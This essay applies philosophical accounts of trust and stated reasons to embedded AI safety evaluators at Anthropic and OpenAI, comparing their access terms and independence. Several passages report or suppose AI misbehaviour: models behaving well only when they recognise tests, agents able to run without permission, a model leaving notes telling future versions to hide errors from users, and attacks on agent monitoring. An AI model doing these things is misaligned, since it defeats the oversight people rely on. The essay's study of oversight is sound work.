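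Baier also proposed a test for such relationships. She thought they are bad to the extent that one side relies on something in the other that would weaken if the other learned of this reliance. A company that behaves well because it fears lawsuits passes, since it will fear them just as much after learning that the public relies on that fear. A company fails if it behaves well because its directors wrongly believe that regulators read every report, and so does an AI model that behaves well only because it believes every task is an evaluation.

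The political scientist Russell Hardin thought trust did not require goodwill. On his account, I trust you if I think it is in your interest to take my interests seriously, usually because you want our relationship to continue. He began a 2002 book with a story from *The Brothers Karamazov*. Between audits, a lieutenant colonel secretly lends army money to a merchant named Trifonov, who always repays it with interest and a present. When the army replaces the colonel, he asks for the last loan back, and Trifonov denies ever receiving any money.

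On Hardin's account, an outsider has to know the trusted party's incentives, and can often work them out from public facts. An AI company that sells subscriptions, for example, wants its customers to renew them. But people who buy nothing from the company have no such relationship with it, and Hardin doubted that citizens usually know enough about their governments to trust them in this way. The incentive can also disappear. A company that thought its next model would put it permanently ahead of everyone else might stop caring what customers and regulators thought of it. With a language model, the developer has an obvious interest in keeping customers, but it is hard to say what interest the model itself has.

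On Katherine Hawley's 2014 account, to trust someone to do something is to believe she has a commitment to do it and to rely on her to meet it. To distrust her is to believe she has the commitment but not rely on her to meet it. Neither attitude fits if she has no commitment. Her motive for keeping her word, whether kindness or vanity, doesn't matter on this account. But an outsider deciding whether to rely on her may still want to know it, because vanity may no longer motivate her once keeping her word requires sacrifice.

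In a 2017 essay, Hawley questioned how much this richer idea of trust adds when people talk about organisations, and leaned towards thinking that the idea of reliance is mostly enough. Passengers can call a train company unreliable without feeling betrayed as they would by a friend. This would simplify the outsider's task, since she could ask whether a company will do what it said and keep questions of loyalty for the people in it. But companies do make explicit promises, and people who discover a broken one usually feel more than disappointment. It is less clear that a language model can make a commitment by writing "I will never do that". If it can't, trusting it and distrusting it are equally mistaken, and the outsider needs to examine the developer's promise instead.

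In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, Onora O'Neill criticised the common aim of rebuilding public trust. More trust isn't better if people place it in swindlers. They need to be able to judge who is trustworthy for a particular task, by which she means honest, competent and reliable. She has said that she trusts a certain teacher to teach small children to read but not to drive the school minibus.

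Outsiders can judge trustworthiness without fully knowing a motive. A builder who says openly that he is in it for the money can be honest, competent and reliable. An evaluator can measure an AI system's competence and reliability at a given task, and partly check its honesty, without determining its motive. O'Neill's example of good evidence of trustworthiness is a shop that takes back socks without asking questions. The shop has made itself vulnerable to its customers, who don't need to know why it adopted the policy.

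### Reasons that bind an insincere speaker

A stated reason can be useful to outsiders even if it isn't the real one. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer pointed out in 1995 that a reason is nearly always more general than the decision it supports. Suppose the hospital's board says it closed the maternity ward because a ward with fewer than 300 births a year has too few for its staff to keep up their skills. That reason applies to every ward with fewer than 300 births. If the board keeps a smaller ward open in a richer town, it has to find a relevant difference, change its reason or admit that it was wrong. The board would have been much freer if it had announced the closure without giving a reason.

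Schauer also saw a drawback to giving reasons. A reason commits a person on cases she hasn't seen yet, so she may later have to choose between a bad decision and an inconsistent one. The board might face that choice over a remote island ward with 200 births a year and no other hospital within reach.

Jon Elster, a social theorist, wrote of the "civilizing force of hypocrisy". In a public debate, a self-interested speaker has to argue in terms of the common good, which limits what he can ask for. For example, a rich man who wants to keep the poor from voting might propose a literacy test, because a wealth requirement would reveal his motive. The test excludes many of the same people and sounds public-spirited, but he has to let poor people who can read vote. If schools improve and more poor people learn to read, he can't easily drop the literacy argument just because it no longer serves him.

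Elster's hypocrite chooses the literacy test because it looks less selfish than it is, and he still gets much of what he wants. A policy that goes slightly against its author's interests may therefore have been chosen carefully to hide a selfish motive. Hypocrisy also won't civilise people unless somebody remembers what they said and can check what they do.

Critics can also hold AI companies to their public statements. Once Anthropic had compared its outside evaluators with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, critics could ask why it had so few evaluators, whatever its motive for the comparison. A language model's stated reasons constrain it less. If Claude refuses a request on the grounds that the answer might help a thief, it may not apply the same reason in another conversation, and usually nobody there will know about the first. Developers can train for consistency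 and users can test for it, but the commitments outsiders can enforce by complaining are mostly those developers make in documents such as Claude's constitution.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems and staff. Earlier arrangements gave outsiders less access. METR once described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots, for which the companies gave it some non-public access and free computing credits (*Clarifying METR's auditing role*). In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute couldn't properly test the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), this left the public with only "OpenAI's word" that they worked. In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement,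 and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

The two companies then announced broader schemes. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said the company wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic would instead show this material to evaluators, who would publish their evidence and conclusions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models.

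| | Anthropic with METR, 15 October 2026 | OpenAI with four assessors, 16 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six METR staff with offices and company computers | Apollo: six people for four months. Transluce: six weeks from early December |
| What they can examine | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Agreed questions. Apollo: whether models subvert controls. Goodfire: model internals during training. METR: the largest reinforcement learning run, and probably monitoring. Transluce: OpenAI's alignment tests |
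| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Apollo: staff whom OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can propose others |
| Publishing | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance | OpenAI can seek redactions of confidential material. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what staff told it |
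| Disputes | METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Apollo and Transluce can say how restrictions affected their conclusions |

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes much of Anthropic's side of the arrangement. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic withholds architecture details because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it generally tries to share them when they matter. METR staff outside the team can't see its work. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, for example, which reviews biological risks, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

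The Anthropic terms came out of bargaining. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, says that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets, and that Anthropic had recently become more open.

The redaction rules for Transluce and Apollo differ. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which describes almost everything an assessor learns inside a company. The nonprofit also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But it keeps editorial control of its report, will disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused, and will send an unredacted version to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's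 board. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

### Altman's pledge

On 12 September, after Amodei had committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), an NPR report, describes this as a vow to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI published principles for assessors that included time to fix problems before publication.

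The November terms don't match the pledge. Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. This is probably the most harmful restriction, because a worried employee may know what to look for but not want her managers to find out that she has been talking.

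OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection "against blind spots" among the company's reasons for using outside assessors. On Schauer's view, OpenAI owes its critics an explanation of why that reason doesn't also support letting assessors hear from staff the company didn't select. Von Arx made nearly the same argument when she said that employees help assessors find what they have missed.

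OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, called the access "deep" and said it covered the tools and models that mattered most for judging safety claims. OpenAI also said in its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, that the assessments supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026.

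The Accord asks for less than Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds it plausible that OpenAI is meeting the Accord. But he points out that OpenAI cited it without mentioning Altman's pledge, which looks like a retreat. He is still glad the assessments are happening, since nobody forced OpenAI to choose four credible partners.

The point about standards is only partly convincing. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a framework for auditing AI companies that AVERI, a new organisation, published in January with 47 co-authors. Transluce plans to document its conditions using another published standard. Both the framework and the standard are new, and OpenAI may be right that nobody has settled how embedding should work. But Anthropic had already given METR far broader access without waiting for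 a standard.

OpenAI hadn't kept Altman's pledge by the end of November, though it still could. Transluce expects wider access early in 2027. This doesn't show that Altman was insincere on 12 September. He may have meant it and then met objections from his lawyers and security staff, or he may have wanted to match a rival that day without thinking much about the details. Hawley argued in a later book that trustworthy people are careful about making commitments as well as keeping them. By that standard, Altman promised too quickly on either explanation.

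### What access can show

Evaluators with good access can find out whether a company's safety practices work, which other outsiders mostly can't do. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of AI systems doing AI research and concluded that the company's report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey about its use of the models, but the sample was too small and the questions were too coarse. METR also reports that, in a three-week exercise, one of its staff attacked part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. These findings are equally useful whatever Anthropic's motives are.

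Evaluators may also find evidence about a company's motives, such as a launch that went ahead the day after a bad test result, or a warning that managers ignored three times. But the companies haven't asked them to investigate why directors made particular decisions. Anthropic keeps legally privileged material from METR, and a company's frankest discussion of a risky launch may well be with its lawyers. Apollo can examine only agreed claims about specific models and periods.

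Inviting evaluators is weak evidence of a company's motive, because a company that feared its own systems would want competent outsiders to look at them, but so would one that hoped to persuade Congress that it needed no new laws. The terms are better evidence, because a company that gives up a veto exposes itself to embarrassing findings. On that measure, Anthropic has risked more than OpenAI. We will learn how much more when the first really unflattering report comes out, particularly if METR says that some of the redactions weren't justified.

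Embedded evaluators may learn more about the motives of AI systems than about those of the companies that make them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concludes that AI agents inside companies plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to start running on a small scale without permission. The evaluators didn't think the agents could make such an operation very hard to stop. UA.News reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors from users.

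Apollo's assessment will investigate this kind of behaviour by examining four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developer's intentions, that demanding tests don't bring out such subversion, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Apollo will be able to see training rewards and the available reasoning. It will also be able to question versions of a model saved at different stages of training, which isn't possible with a chief executive.

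### Reasons made for outsiders

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks that openness can make stated reasons less honest. His argument in "Transparency Is Surveillance" develops a remark in O'Neill's lectures. Experts often act on reasons that non-experts can't follow. If the public demands an explanation, experts can invent one that it will accept, or they can limit themselves to actions they know how to explain, which leads to worse decisions.

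Suppose the hospital's most experienced midwife thinks the maternity ward is becoming unsafe. She has noticed that staff hesitate at shift changes and are slow to react when a birth goes wrong, but she couldn't convince a newspaper with this. The board believes her and closes the ward, but gives the number of births as its reason. A critic then finds another ward with the same number of births that is still open, and accuses the board of using a pretext. The critic is right that the number of births wasn't the real reason, but the board was in fact acting on safety. The board might instead leave the ward open because it has no figure to justify closing it.

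An AI company could do the same. A researcher who has read thousands of a model's outputs may feel that something is wrong with it long before a test shows it. If the company expects to defend each delay in public, she may wait for a test result before asking for a delay. Developers can create the same problem in an AI model if they reward it for how its reasoning reads.

Nguyen still thinks experts need scrutiny, because transparency exposes corruption. He thinks people who depend on experts will always have to balance transparency against trust. Embedded evaluators can partly ease this tension because they are experts themselves. The researcher could tell a METR evaluator about her unease without turning it into a statistic. The public would still have to trust METR's account of the conversation, but METR has less at stake in the launch than the company does.

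This works only if the researcher can speak informally. Under its terms, Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule has a reasonable basis, since employees can be wrong and may repeat gossip. But OpenAI will probably confirm only remarks it has checked and perhaps reworded, so the public may again get a reason prepared for outsiders. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limited Apollo's conclusions.

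### Too few and too dependent

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He welcomes METR's access but expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with documents. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examination, but Krell notes that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners.

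A small team can still catch a widespread problem if it chooses what to examine. Suppose a company makes 1,000 safety decisions in a year, and evaluators study 50 of them at random. If the company broke its rules in 20 of the 1,000, the evaluators have nearly a two in three chance of finding at least one violation. That chance falls to one in twenty if the company broke its rules only once, and that one violation could be the one that matters. Krell's objection is therefore strongest for rare, serious failures. It is also stronger when the company chooses which decisions the team can see, because the sample is then no longer random.

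AI tools can help a small team read more, but with some loss of accuracy. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack, wrote that the AI agents they used for analysis were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes this to show how incomplete the investigation was.

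But the magazine's main complaint is about independence. OpenAI chose the assessors, set different terms for each and can approve individual team members. It also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones discloses that its parent company has sued OpenAI, but readers can check these points. A company that admits strangers to its most sensitive systems has to screen them, and Transluce says OpenAI may screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. But an outsider can't tell whether a rejected evaluator was a security risk or an awkward critic unless the evaluator is free to disclose the rejection.

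Companies pay the firms that audit their accounts, a familiar problem that can also arise with AI evaluators. Transluce isn't taking money from OpenAI, although OpenAI will cover its computing costs. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no shares in the company and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its work, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests some independence, but companies rarely make such offers to auditors who are about to assess them.

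Evaluators who refuse money still need access, which only the companies can give. The interest in keeping a good relationship, which Hardin's account of trust relies on, could therefore make an evaluator gentler with the company. But an evaluator also needs a reputation for honesty, because its approval would be worthless without one. There is some evidence about which incentive is stronger. Five months after METR published its critical review of Anthropic's report, Anthropic gave it the best access of any evaluator. So at least one company didn't punish criticism, though METR knew that it could have.

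Regulators could remove much of this dependence by appointing the evaluators and making companies admit them, as they do with banks. Anthropic concedes that its comparison with bank examiners is imperfect, according to Clubic. Bank examiners answer to a public authority, and a bank can't make them leave.

### Where inspection doesn't reach

At least one legal rule depends on a company's reasons. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions when they allowed OpenAI to become a public benefit corporation. The most important, in the campaign's view, requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they make safety and security decisions.

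Unlike most rules, this one forbids a consideration rather than an act. If two directors voted to release the same model on the same evidence, only the one who thought about revenue would have broken the rule, and even she might not know it. To enforce it, an attorney general would need the methods that courts use to find pretext, along with emails and drafts that an embedded evaluator may never see. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro reports that its attorney general accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over such documents, though usually long after the decision.

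Other decisions fall outside both rules and inspection because nobody thought of them in advance. Suppose a company discovers that an unreleased model is far better than expected at finding weaknesses in other companies' software. It could tell the government, warn the other companies, use the knowledge itself or say nothing. The evaluators may have finished their work by then, or their terms may prevent them from publishing anything about internal models. What happens in the first few days depends mostly on what the people in charge want.

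When an AI system works for hours without review, or does work that its reviewers can't follow, people are relying on how it will act in situations that nobody tested. Its record in tested situations helps them predict this, unless it behaved well because it recognised the tests.

Outsiders who don't know the motive can still limit how much freedom they grant at once. A regulator can let a company decide for itself only where others can reverse the decision, and a developer can let an AI system act alone on tasks that someone checks afterwards. They can extend that freedom as the record of good behavior grows. That record is least reliable for predicting behavior in decisions that nobody can undo, because an agent that behaved well only to win more freedom would have the same record.
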